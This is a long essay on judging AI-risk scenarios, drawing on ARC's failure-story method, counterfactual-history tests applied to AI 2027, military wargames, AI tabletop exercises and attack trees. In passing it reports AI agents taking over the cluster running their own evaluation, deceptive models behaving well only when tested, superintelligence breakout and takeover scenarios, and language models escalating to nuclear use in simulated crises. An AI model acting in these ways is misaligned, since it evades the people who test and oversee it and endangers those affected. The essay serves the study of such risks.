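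This is a reasonable defence of simple test cases, but insisting on the worst case still has a drawback. The latent-knowledge report declines to rely on extra cameras and sensors, partly because any success would be "at best an empirical contingency". A developer who needs to protect something next year might still want them, even without a guarantee that they would work.

One of the stories looks less exotic since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say the attack, in which the agents took over the cluster running their own evaluation, unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. It lacked some escalations, such as the agents seeing humans as obstacles. The attack also resembles the corrupted benchmarks in the 2021 essay.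 But people discovered the attack, while the 2021 story depends on a deception they can't detect.

A harder objection came from a commenter who was summarising the essay for a newsletter. He suggested that one story defeats every method. In it, the designers fail to consider some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that fails there, and disaster follows. This story is always plausible, so the loop would never end. That raises the question of why Christiano's stories count and this one does not.

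Christiano answered that he would start with roughly that general story. He would then ask what kind of model the training had produced and why the misfire would lead it to kill people. He might attack the story by showing that some other model does better on the training data or is easier to learn. He considers a story plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all the details. Nobody can fill in billions of parameters, so he examines a limited number of details and then makes a judgement. The commenter accepted that the method worked for Christiano but said he couldn't reproduce the judgement.

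Christiano agreed that the method requires discretion. His essay had compared it with early cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. The comparison is encouraging, but alignment researchers may not reach such definitions. Christiano admits that nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify a graph.

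Other readers thought his task was impossible, since any method would surely fail under some conditions. He estimated a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method that appears to work, and attributed his optimism largely to intuition. If every method fails, he hopes to find a simple situation that explains why, which he would also count as a success.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The latent-knowledge report expressed hope that by the end of 2022 there would be either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. ARC has since moved to a different agenda. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), its writer had found the problem philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

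ARC's newer work tries to estimate how often a failure would happen, which a failure story leaves out. Running the model many times and counting failures can miss rare ones, because a model that fails catastrophically on one input in a billion will pass a million random tests about 99.9% of the time. A deceptive model may also behave well whenever it recognises a test. ARC wants to calculate the probability of failure from the model's weights, then train the model to lower it. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there is a way to estimate average behaviour from the weights that does at least as well as sampling. The principle covers typical networks with random weights, but trained networks are far from random.

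*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center, describes the gaps in the center's work. The team can beat sampling on simple networks with random weights, but it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to handle the structure that training adds. Work on detecting when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons, which is close to the old vault problem, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the hope into a precise conjecture.

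ARC still plans for the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled like that, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. The approach assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of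 reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

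## Rules from counterfactual history for keeping steps plausible

Christiano counts a failure story as plausible when he can see some believable way to fill in its details, but at least one careful reader couldn't reproduce that judgement. Historians and political scientists have argued for much longer about how to judge plausibility, because they often use counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. A counterfactual has an antecedent (the imagined change), a consequent (the claimed result) and connecting principles (the assumptions that lead from one to the other). In the claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo, one connecting principle is that no other crisis would have started the war.

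Nobody can directly check a claim about what would have happened, since the imagined events never took place. Levy (2015) writes in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that history could have taken endless paths from any starting point, and that scholars need some way to choose among them.

### Six tests

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for judging counterfactuals in their 1996 book *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, comments on them one by one. Most of the examples below come from Levy and from Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*

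| Test | What the author must do | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State the change, the result and the path between them | "No assassination at Sarajevo" is too loose, because Austria might have reacted differently to a shot that killed only the archduke's wife than to no attack at all |
| Cotenability | Use only assumptions that can hold together | Robert Fogel imagined America without railways but with earlier cars, though people able to build cars could also have built trains |
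| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few known facts as possible | The archduke's car keeps to its planned route and never stops in front of the assassin |
| Consistency with theory | Rely on well-established theories | The claim that Hitler would have backed down if Britain and France had shown they would fight relies on the theory of deterrence |
| Consistency with statistics | Rely on well-established statistical patterns | Jay Winter used pre-war life-insurance records to estimate how many Britons would have died in 1914–18 without the war |
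| Projectability | Draw out consequences that people can check elsewhere | Kennedy's officials said that a firmer president would have kept Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but later Soviet evidence suggests that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve |

The economic historian Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out the contradiction. Levy mentions a possible repair, in which laws, finance or politics block railways but not cars. Whoever writes the counterfactual would then have to defend that obstacle too.

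The imagined change in a counterfactual can also prevent the outcome it is supposed to lead to. Lebow imagines that Richard Nixon had won the very close election of 1960. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, so he might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But for the same reason, he might have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put the missiles in.

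Virmajoki thinks Tetlock and Belkin ask too much when they want the imagined change itself to fit the connecting principles. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. We know that if there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later, even though the growth rate makes 8,000 impossible at that point. On this view, a historian may change one thing without explaining how the change came about.

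The minimal-rewrite rule, which goes back to Max Weber, is to change as little of history as possible. To find out what Ronald Reagan contributed to the end of the Cold War, a historian could invent a long story in which he loses the 1980 election. Or the historian could imagine that the bullet that hit him in 1981 had lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ, which Lebow finds more plausible. The more an author changes, the harder it is to predict what anyone would do. Levy doubts, for example, that anyone can work out whether a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War, because whatever made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else.

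Critics use the minimal rewrite rule to argue against whole books. Extinct's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* says Richards rejected Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* because its starting point didn't fit what we know about Darwin's contemporaries. But Lebow warns against merely counting changes, because several small, realistic changes may be more believable than one strange one.

A long chain of consequences can make a scenario implausible even when the first change is tiny. In Lebow's example, Mozart lives to sixty-five and founds a style that holds back romanticism and then nationalism, so neither the world wars nor the Holocaust happens. If each link has a 50% chance, a chain of five has about a 3% chance and a chain of eight less than half a percent.

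The last three tests require knowledge that scholars often lack. Lebow says that international relations has no generally accepted theories. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought can produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki isn't troubled by this and would rather set the schools' versions side by side to map the pasts and futures that current theories allow. Lebow asks authors only to name the theories they rely on, so that readers can judge them.

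### Which alternatives should count

Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule in *Virtual History*, a collection of counterfactual essays he edited. Under it, historians should consider only alternatives that the evidence of the time shows "contemporaries actually considered". *The virtual past master*, a Times Higher Education profile of Ferguson, calls this the "one inviolable rule" of counterfactual history. According to *Ferguson 1999*, a set of reading notes on his introduction, he wanted to avoid treating the past as if it could only have gone one way, without allowing an unmanageable infinity of possible pasts.

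Lebow objects that the rule would exclude accidents, illness, weather and impulse, as well as anything considered by people who left no records. For example, it would exclude a scenario without the wrong turn at Sarajevo, because nobody there had considered that option. Lebow also points out that Ferguson breaks the rule. In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson argued that a stronger German army might have averted the First World War, and pointed to a 1913 plan to add 300,000 men. But the chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and Ferguson himself called the extra spending "politically impossible". Ferguson also left out the other side's response. If France and Russia had each added half as many men, Germany would have been no better off. The AI Futures Project's question about equilibrium should catch this omission.

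Levy quotes with approval a broader version of the rule from the diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder, who says historians should also examine options that leaders could have taken but failed to see. Levy adds that historians must explain why the leaders missed them. If a message went astray in a system that normally worked, a scenario in which the leaders take the option requires only a small change to history. If they ignored the option because they couldn't afford it, the author has to change the state's finances as well.

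Other historians reject counterfactual history entirely. According to the Irish Examiner's *Making history*, E. P. Thompson called it "unhistorical shit" and E. H. Carr called it a "parlour game". In *Altered Pasts* (2013), quoted by Levy, Richard Evans objected more specifically that "wishful thinking is everywhere" in the genre. Levy connects this to Carr's older complaint that authors choose the turning points and consequences that suit their politics.

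Evans's charge fits some of the work well. Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. As Lebow points out, that outcome also requires Germany to defeat Russia, run the continent for the benefit of others, start no more wars and grow into a liberal country, and Ferguson doesn't show how any of this would happen.

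Levy replies that a counterfactual needn't end in a different world, and he criticises Evans for defining it as though it did. Frank Harvey studied what Al Gore would have done as president and concluded that he would probably have invaded Iraq too. An author who is willing to find that the change makes no difference is less open to the charge of wishful thinking. Levy concedes that scholars who believe in chance and scholars who believe in deep causes often reach opposite conclusions about the same event, and he takes this as a reason to have rules.

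Lebow also defends changes that break the minimal-rewrite rule, which he calls "miracle" counterfactuals. John Mueller asked whether the superpowers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. No small change could remove those weapons from history, since a century of physics would have to go differently. The question is useful because people who credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace have to say what would have happened otherwise. But the events that follow a miracle must still be plausible. Mueller kept the Cuban missile crisis in his imagined world, and Lebow asks why Khrushchev would have sent missiles to Cuba with only conventional warheads. The AI Futures Project similarly assumes wise American leadership in *AI 2040* and then tries to keep everyone else believable.

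### One step of *AI 2027*

In February 2027 of the story, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model and narrows the company's lead. This step makes a good test case. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes it in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI's month-by-month review of the scenario, though he expects humans to lose control on a similar schedule.

The **clarity** rule applies to scenarios unchanged. The step specifies a thief, an object, a month and an effect. A writer could still ask whether the Americans notice the theft. They must, because Washington reacts to it in the story, and an undetected theft would lead to different events. Levy recommends only moderate detail, because each added detail makes the exact event less likely.

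**Cotenability** applies more strictly to stepwise scenarios than to history, because each event has to follow from the one before, whereas Virmajoki's historian can change one thing directly. The theft requires OpenBrain to have a lead worth stealing and secrets that an outsider can get. Harms thinks secrets leak easily through spies and through researchers who change employers, chat at parties and publish results. He therefore considers it "very wrong" to write about one company whose competitors are three months or more behind. If so, the leaks that help China should also keep other American companies close to OpenBrain.

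The answer, as Harms reports it, is that gaps will widen because access to the best models helps a company build the next ones. Rivals can pick up ideas in casual conversation, but they can't get a model's weights that way. The assumptions can therefore be consistent if having the model matters much more than knowing how its makers built it.

**The minimal-rewrite rule** can't be applied directly to a scenario set in February 2027, because there is no historical record to stay close to. The writer should instead depart from existing trends as little as possible and give each actor a motive it already has. Thinking about incentives can also reveal steps that extrapolating trends would miss. Kokotajlo said in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI made him realise that companies a few months behind the leader would start calling for regulation,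 since they would no longer gain from a free race.

Harms judges the theft by the same standard and finds it doubtful. He thinks China likes to follow closely behind the leader and will be content with that for now. He expects it to steal algorithmic improvements, but doubts it will have used much of its intelligence capacity on stealing Agent-2's weights by that February. In *AI 2027* the Chinese are falling behind, but Harms isn't convinced that they are or that they feel they are. This disagreement is about the present, so both sides can look for evidence.

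A weakness of the substitute is that a writer who stays close to trends leaves out accidents, as Lifland noticed in his own team's scenario. Historians have many recorded accidents to choose from, and the small change they make is often to suppose that one didn't happen. Harms lists events that could disturb that scenario, such as tariffs on chips, a war between a superpower and its neighbour, or the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. In early 1914, a writer who followed trends and incentives might have predicted a European war, but would have had little reason to make it start with a wrong turn in Sarajevo.

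Ferguson's rule is easier to apply in one respect, because the contemporaries are alive and a writer can ask them what they are considering. But intelligence services don't announce their plans, so a writer who allowed only moves on the public record would have to leave out most spying.

**Consistency with theory** does little to settle whether the theft is plausible, because a reader who believes that states take risks when a rival pulls ahead will accept it, while one who believes that China prefers to follow will not. The useful part of the rule is Lebow's modest request that the author name the theory.

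**Consistency with statistics** would mean finding out how often states have stolen comparable secrets and how soon they could use them. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949, four years after the original. One case isn't a statistic, but the Soviets still needed the materials to build the bomb, just as China would need the chips to run and improve Agent-2. Levy thinks demanding statistics for every claim goes too far, since none could show whether President Gore would have invaded Iraq.

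**Projectability** is easier to satisfy here than in history. The step assumes that whoever has a model's weights has nearly caught up with its developer. Companies already publish the weights of some models, so a researcher can check whether the firms that download them keep pace with the developer or fall behind again at the next release. The predicted event also has a date, so researchers can later check whether it happened. Virmajoki objects that people preparing for the future can't wait for such tests to finish, which is a good reason to begin with the consequences that are already visible.

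Scholars later added a test that is at least as useful for this step. Levy asks authors to consider "redirecting" counterfactuals, later events that bring history back to its original course. For example, a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often given as a cause of the American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another such incident would soon have come along.

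Harms treats the theft in much this way. He doubts it will happen, but thinks China may have begun to nationalise its AI companies by then, and that Washington would react to this much as it reacts to the theft in the story. By his own account, then, his doubt doesn't much affect the plot. A critic who wants to show that the story is implausible at this point also has to rule out other events that could have the same effect.

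### The scenario contest

The AI Futures Project invited others to write alternatives to *AI 2027*, and about fifteen did. Kokotajlo told Sun that the entries were mostly of "very low levels of quality". He said that in one, life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of its data centre and takes over, and that others skip long stretches of time. He didn't give a list of tests that a writer could apply in advance.

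Going by his description, the entry with the sudden breakout would also do badly on the six tests. It fails on clarity because it gives no path from the normal world to the takeover. It also has a cotenability problem much like Fogel's. A company that can build a superintelligence would presumably have built somewhat weaker systems first, and those should already have disturbed normal life. The entrant could reply that a new method will produce superintelligence with no weaker systems along the way. Kokotajlo might still find that implausible, but he and the entrant would then be arguing about a stated assumption.

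It is less clear whether the skipped years are a problem. None of the six tests forbids a jump from 2027 to 2032 if the author says what happened in between. Levy's advice to keep causal chains short would count against the jump, but it would also count against the later years of *AI 2027*.

From Kokotajlo's point of view, the tests might even favour the wrong entries. An entry with four events and a reason for each could pass more easily than *AI 2027*, where each extra detail could fail a test. Kokotajlo wants the detail because he thinks writers learn from having to supply it. Lebow claims only that his criteria help weed out poor counterfactuals, and says they can't validate the rest. Judges using such criteria could have rejected the worst entries and explained why, but they would still have needed their own view of the future to pick a winner.

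## Military wargames and planning against an opponent

An author who writes a scenario alone chooses every side's moves. Niall Ferguson could give Germany a larger army in 1913 and leave the French and Russian armies as they were, because no one was playing the other side. In a wargame, people play opposing sides, and each move must answer the other side's last one. When the players mostly talk through their moves, people also call it a tabletop exercise.

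The AI Futures Project uses war planning to explain why it wants detail in AI proposals. If a general only suggests landing everyone in one place and driving to the capital, his colleagues have little to examine. They have more if he names the army group for each beach, the date by which it should take the next city, and the direction from which he expects a counterattack. A wargame adds an opponent who wants the counterattack to succeed and may launch it from another direction.

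### A turn in an Army wargame

US Army staffs war-game a draft plan, which they call a course of action, before the commander chooses one. An article in Small Wars Journal lists the seven steps in an Army manual:

1. Gather the tools, such as a map and markers for the units.
2. List all friendly forces, so that the plan uses only units that are actually available.
3. List the assumptions.
4. List the known critical events, such as a river crossing, and the decision points, where the commander will have to choose between actions.
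5. Select a method. The staff can go through the battlefield in belts, follow one line of advance, or examine a single critical place.
6. Select a way to record the results.
7. Play the operation and assess it.

Someone who wants America to win a race to superintelligence could do steps two to four alone, on paper. They would have to write down which companies, chips and agencies their plan relies on, what they assume about China, and when a president has to make a decision.

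The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for staff officers, explains how to wargame a plan. Each turn covers a fixed stretch of time, usually six to eight hours for a brigade, and has three parts: action, reaction and counteraction. In the guide's example, Task Force 3 attacks an enemy company on an objective called Sword. A second enemy company, on an objective called Club, counterattacks. Task Force 1 then fires on Club to keep that company from interfering. If the plan had been only "Task Force 3 seizes Sword", it would have left out Task Force 1, and the staff might have sent it somewhere else.

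The intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries, within reason, to win. One ground rule is that the others should not get frustrated when the officer does this well. Staff are also supposed to set aside what they think the commander wants, and to avoid defending a plan because they wrote it. After the three moves, the leader decides what happened. A calculator that compares the two sides' combat power can estimate casualties, but the leader estimates the effects on civilians and the surrounding area by judgement alone.

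A recorder writes down each exchange with the forces it needed, how long it took and any decision it forced. In the Sword example, the commander needs to know where the enemy's armoured reserve is. The staff turn such decisions into conditional instructions. For example, if more than a reinforced company is defending an objective, the two leading battalions stop and defend until attack aircraft have weakened the enemy. The staff tie each instruction to places that scouts will watch, so that the commander learns in time which situation has arisen.

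Writers of AI scenarios could borrow this. A reader of *AI 2027* could ask what an outsider could observe before the committee's vote on slowing down that would indicate the likely result. The Army also recommends spending a third of the planning time on the main plan and two-thirds on its branches and follow-up operations, because no battle goes according to plan. Most published AI scenarios give most of their pages to the main storyline.

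Time limits how much of a plan soldiers can wargame. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, about the same for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each later turn. A three-hour session therefore covers four or five turns, which for a brigade is between one and two days of fighting. *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* argues that no headquarters above a battalion can finish a plan in one session.

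The friendly side also has an advantage when it is attacking, because it makes the last move in every turn and may go back and change its first one. This makes sense, since the purpose is to improve the plan, but someone testing whether a plan or argument holds up should let the opponent answer last at least some of the time.

### Friction

Plans can fail even without an enemy's interference. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* was published posthumously in 1832, used the word "friction" for the small difficulties that make real operations go worse than planned. He gave the example of a traveller who decides late in the day to cover two more stages before nightfall, which should take four or five hours on a good road with fresh horses. At the next station there are no horses, or only bad ones, then the country becomes hilly and the road poor, and in the end he is glad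 to find any bed. Clausewitz thought armies were especially prone to friction because they consist of individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay.

A wargame reveals some of the friction in a plan. When players have to state each unit's route and timing, they may discover that two units need the same bridge. But a wargame misses much of the rest, such as someone oversleeping or misreading the map, because a player's order normally takes effect as soon as the player gives it.

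AI scenarios have the same weakness. The hardware engineer who objected to the robot factories in *AI 2027* was talking about friction, which affects every side. Late permits and broken machines would slow both a misaligned AI trying to build its own industry and a government trying to install monitoring equipment in every data centre before the AI is ready. A writer who applies friction only to the side they expect to lose is assuming the outcome without arguing for it.

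Caffrey found in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* that fog, friction and chance had affected the development of wargaming itself, often in ways that the designers and sponsors of games did not intend.

### Newport and the Pacific

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, spent much of their time playing out a war against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during World War II, told students there in 1960 that officers had replayed the war so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The National Interest's *Could The U.S. Navy's War Plan Orange Be Used Against China?* recounts as legend a version in which he made an exception for kamikaze attacks.

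Norman Friedman, who wrote a history of the games for the government, gives a more qualified account in an essay for the Hoover Institution. Each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game" that usually simulated some or all of the current war plan. The evaluator's comments on the 1933 game led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the Pacific plan into an advance in stages through the islands, which the navy carried out in 1943–45. Soon after the revision, the navy moved the college out of the Chief's office and into its education system, and navy leaders stopped asking for the college's views on the design of new ships. The games kept some influence, because only officers who had played them could join the War Plans Division, which also received reports on them.

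A second Hoover Institution essay calls Nimitz's remark part of a myth. It argues that traditional officers often overlooked or dismissed the games, which mattered mainly because they trained the people who later ran the war. Faculty let students question the rules, and many students first thought hard about aircraft or submarines during a game. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded American carriers at Midway, learned from the games what aircraft could do.

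The college's records also show how a finding can become an assumption. In games of the late 1920s, slow supply ships held the American fleet to 11 knots or less, and Japanese submarines did it enormous damage. For a game in the early 1930s, the organisers let the fleet cruise at 14 knots and sent the slower ships in later convoys. The change may have been sensible, but the later convoys still had to cross the same ocean, and players who started from the new assumption might never face the submarine problem that had prompted it.

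### What happened at Midway

The best-known wargaming story is about a Japanese game played before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, an overview by the US Navy's historians, gives the popular version. The Japanese officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, with very similar results, but the umpire ruled his moves impossible and restored the lost Japanese ships.

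In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the museum curator Rob Doane examined the evidence for the story that an umpire was overruled in Japanese naval wargames. Admiral Yamamoto held the games aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May 1942. No records survive, and the story comes from one witness, the naval aviator Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it in 1951. By his account, the American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and the umpire's dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki Matome, who was running the games, reduced the hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* sank, but it was back in service in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji.

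That differs slightly from the popular version, since the bombers in the game flew from land, while the real damage came from American carriers waiting in ambush. Fuchida is also an unreliable witness. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show they were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender.

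Even if he told the truth this time, Ugaki had a good reason for his ruling. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway found the carriers, dropped dozens of bombs on them and hit nothing. High-altitude bombers of the period rarely hit moving ships. Doane concludes that the ruling was sound.

Ugaki may have been right that the bombers' success was improbable, but the players could still have learned something useful by working out what the operation would look like after the loss of two carriers. He could have noted that the hits were unlikely and had the players continue from there for an hour. The planners did take one precaution against American carriers appearing unexpectedly, telling the carrier commander, Nagumo Chūichi, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed for use against ships. On the morning of the battle, he ordered those aircraft rearmed for a second attack on the island.

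Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whose history *Shattered Sword* corrected much of the older account of Midway, dismissed the Japanese wargames before the battle as "four days of scripted silliness". Their view has support that doesn't depend on Fuchida, since the chief umpire, Ugaki, was also chief of staff to Yamamoto, whose plan the games were testing. The Japanese navy had relied on such games for decades and credited them with its victory over Russia in 1904–05. According to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, its games had since acquired a "deterministic quality", with officers using the insights as evidence. Officers who treat a game as proof have a strong motive to get the result they want.

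### Vietnam and the Persian Gulf

In the early 1960s the Pentagon ran a series of secret games about Vietnam under the name Sigma. The two 1964 games tested a theory then popular in Washington, that gradually heavier bombing would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The players representing Hanoi sent more men south. The American side then had to choose between a much larger war and a retreat. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, took part in the second 1964 game.

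The bombing campaign began in March 1965 and followed much the same gradual pattern. By 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), the historian H. R. McMaster argues that the games should have made officials reconsider the strategy but did not.

Sigma is a clearer case than Midway of planners ignoring a finding, but a sceptical official could have objected that Americans played the North Vietnamese, so their stubbornness was a guess about how Hanoi would behave. It was a good guess, but the game could show only that gradual pressure would fail if Hanoi was that stubborn. That was still worth knowing, because the case for bombing depended on Hanoi giving way and offered little reason to expect it.

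Millennium Challenge 2002 was much bigger. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with thousands of real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the Americans couldn't intercept them. When the Americans issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

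The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. There is a defence for this, although people usually describe it as cheating. The organisers had real units booked for a limited period and other things to try out with them, so stopping after a few days would have wasted most of the exercise. Some of them also thought the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to shore. Restarting a game also doesn't erase what the players learned in the first round.

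The organisers later restricted what Van Riper could do with his air defences, and he gave up his command in protest. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, conceded in its own report that the limits on his side had ended up scripting the result, but it had already announced that the exercise supported its new ideas about fighting. Counting the restricted second round as a success is what damaged the test.

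In Vietnam and the Gulf, and partly at Midway, games revealed gaps and planners ignored them. These cases may not be typical, because people retell them for what happened next. If a game in 1955 predicted a disaster that never came, hardly anyone would remember that the planners were right to ignore it. The 1933 game at Newport had the opposite result and is much less famous than Midway. Nobody has counted how often planners act on games, and a fair count would have to include warnings that turned out to be wrong.

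In the Midway and Gulf wargames, findings could get lost because people responsible for the plan could also change the result. Someone writing an AI scenario is always in that position, since they decide what the opponent does, whether it works and what to keep in the final draft.

### Tabletop exercises about AI

The AI Futures Project used games to reduce this problem. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, with players acting as governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo said in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that when the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, it would stop writing, play several games and use them as inspiration for what came next. The project values the exercises partly because each player follows the incentives of one role, which brings the story closer to the equilibrium the project looks for in written scenarios.

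The team considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario but decided to write its own from scratch. That was probably wise, because any single game depends a great deal on who plays the president.

Kokotajlo's favourite example of something learned from a game is the lie detector. AI systems in the game were doing all the research, and they were somewhat better than people and thought about fifty times as fast. Someone asked whether the AIs could design a better polygraph. The team decided they probably could, which changed the rest of the game.

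Treaties became easier. Normally each president's advisers ask how they would know whether the other country was keeping its promises. With a reliable lie detector, both countries could test their entire leadership every day, asking whether anyone, to the best of their knowledge, was breaking the treaty or planning to. A government could then cheat only if its own chain of command didn't know. The president in the game also began testing officials for loyalty. Many were only pretending to be loyal, and the crisis that followed included a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about any of this before it came up.

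The idea gives people who hope for an agreement between America and China a mechanism they lacked, and it challenges those who argue that no such agreement could be verified. It also rests on hidden assumptions. The AIs that design the detector have to be honest, or the treaty depends on a machine that a misaligned system controls. Each government has to trust a detector that the other's AI may have designed. Leaders also have to submit to it, although the game suggests that a president's own officials would have good reasons to fear it.

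False alarms would add friction too. Suppose that the treaty covers 100 officials on each side and that the detector wrongly accuses an honest person once in every hundred tests. With 200 tests a day, there would be two false alarms a day on average, and only about one day a week without any. The two governments would need a procedure for handling them, and a cheat who was caught could claim to be another false alarm. The players didn't have to work this out during the game, because they treated the detector as successful once the team had agreed that it was possible. The game gave the authors an idea they had lacked, but that idea still needed the same step-by-step examination as any other.

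*Intelligence Rising* is a game about advanced AI development in which players run governments and technology companies and choose research and policies over several rounds. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 sessions. They found that races between players were destabilising, and that international agreements came up repeatedly but were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the work, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game. These lessons draw on the experience of the facilitators, who could notice patterns that no player saw but had also helped shape the games.

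In one of its 2025 exercises, called the robot insurgency, the American research institute RAND had players act as senior US officials responding to a wave of cyberattacks. The players didn't know at first whether a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own was responsible, and the right response depended heavily on the answer. Abstract arguments about AI takeover usually skip this uncertainty, because the reader already knows that the AI is responsible. A scenario author can make the same mistake by letting officials in the story react to facts that only the author knows.

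In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated crises in which leading language models, instead of people, played the heads of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the crises.

### What games cannot show

A figure like 95% describes what certain models did under the rules of a certain game, where no real cities were at risk. It might be a reason to keep those models away from nuclear decisions, but it isn't the probability that a real crisis would end in nuclear war.

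The same goes for games with human players, which also have very small samples. Suppose a team plays its AI scenario four times and the AI takes over in three of them. If the sessions were independent trials of the same process, the 95% confidence interval for the takeover rate would run from about 20% to 99%. More sessions would narrow that range, but even forty with the same rules and the same kinds of player would only give a good estimate of how such people play the game, not of what will happen in the future.

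A wargame's rules determine much of its outcome. If an organiser decides that AI research speeds up fifty-fold in the third round, the players can explore what follows but can't test whether the speed-up will happen. The players' own beliefs also affect the outcome. In one session of the *AI 2027* game, the human characters all came to follow the advice of their superintelligent AIs. That might be a warning about how people would lose control, or it might equally reflect the views of people who attend such exercises, many of whom already believe that advice from a superintelligence would be extremely good. A room of trade unionists or Chinese officials might have rejected the advice.

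Organisers can partly correct for this by changing the players and keeping everything else the same. If bankers, soldiers and AI researchers all break the treaty in the second round, the weakness is probably in the treaty or the rules about it. If only the soldiers break it, the organisers have learned whose beliefs matter and can ask the soldiers why they did it.

A game can at least reliably show that a move exists. If one player finds a way around a treaty, the treaty has a hole, however rarely other players would find it. An umpire can still object that the move would never work, as Ugaki did, but the argument is then about that move. As with Christiano's failure stories, finding no hole proves much less, because four people had an afternoon to look for one and a real opponent may have years.

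## Attack trees and threat models in security engineering

Security engineers can miss a hole in a system, just as wargame players can miss one in a plan, so many engineers list the possible routes of attack in advance. They often use an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals joined by AND (the attacker needs all of them) or OR (any one is enough).

Engineers write a threat model before they build an attack tree. Schneier (1999) remarked in *Attack Trees*, the article from which most engineers know the method, that "security" means little until someone adds "Secure from whom?" or "Secure for how long?" A threat model addresses such questions by stating who or what could cause a harm, by which routes and with what means.

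### Four questions before the tree

A threat model usually covers the assets worth protecting, the adversary, the entry points and the existing defences. *Threat Modeling* (Zeng, 2017), a set of lecture slides from Temple University, uses the university library's online system as an example. A stranger can connect to the system and probe it from outside. A student with an account can also query its database, so the library has at least two kinds of adversary with different means. The entry points include people as well as machines, since an employee with access can be tricked. One defence is a firewall, which removes entry points by blocking every connection except the one the website needs.

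The engineer also has to decide what to leave out. Zeng's example is earthquakes, which matter more to a computer centre in California than to one in Pennsylvania. Linköping University's *Summary of information security lectures* (2022) recommends writing down what is out of scope, along with any assumptions about the system, its surroundings and its attackers.

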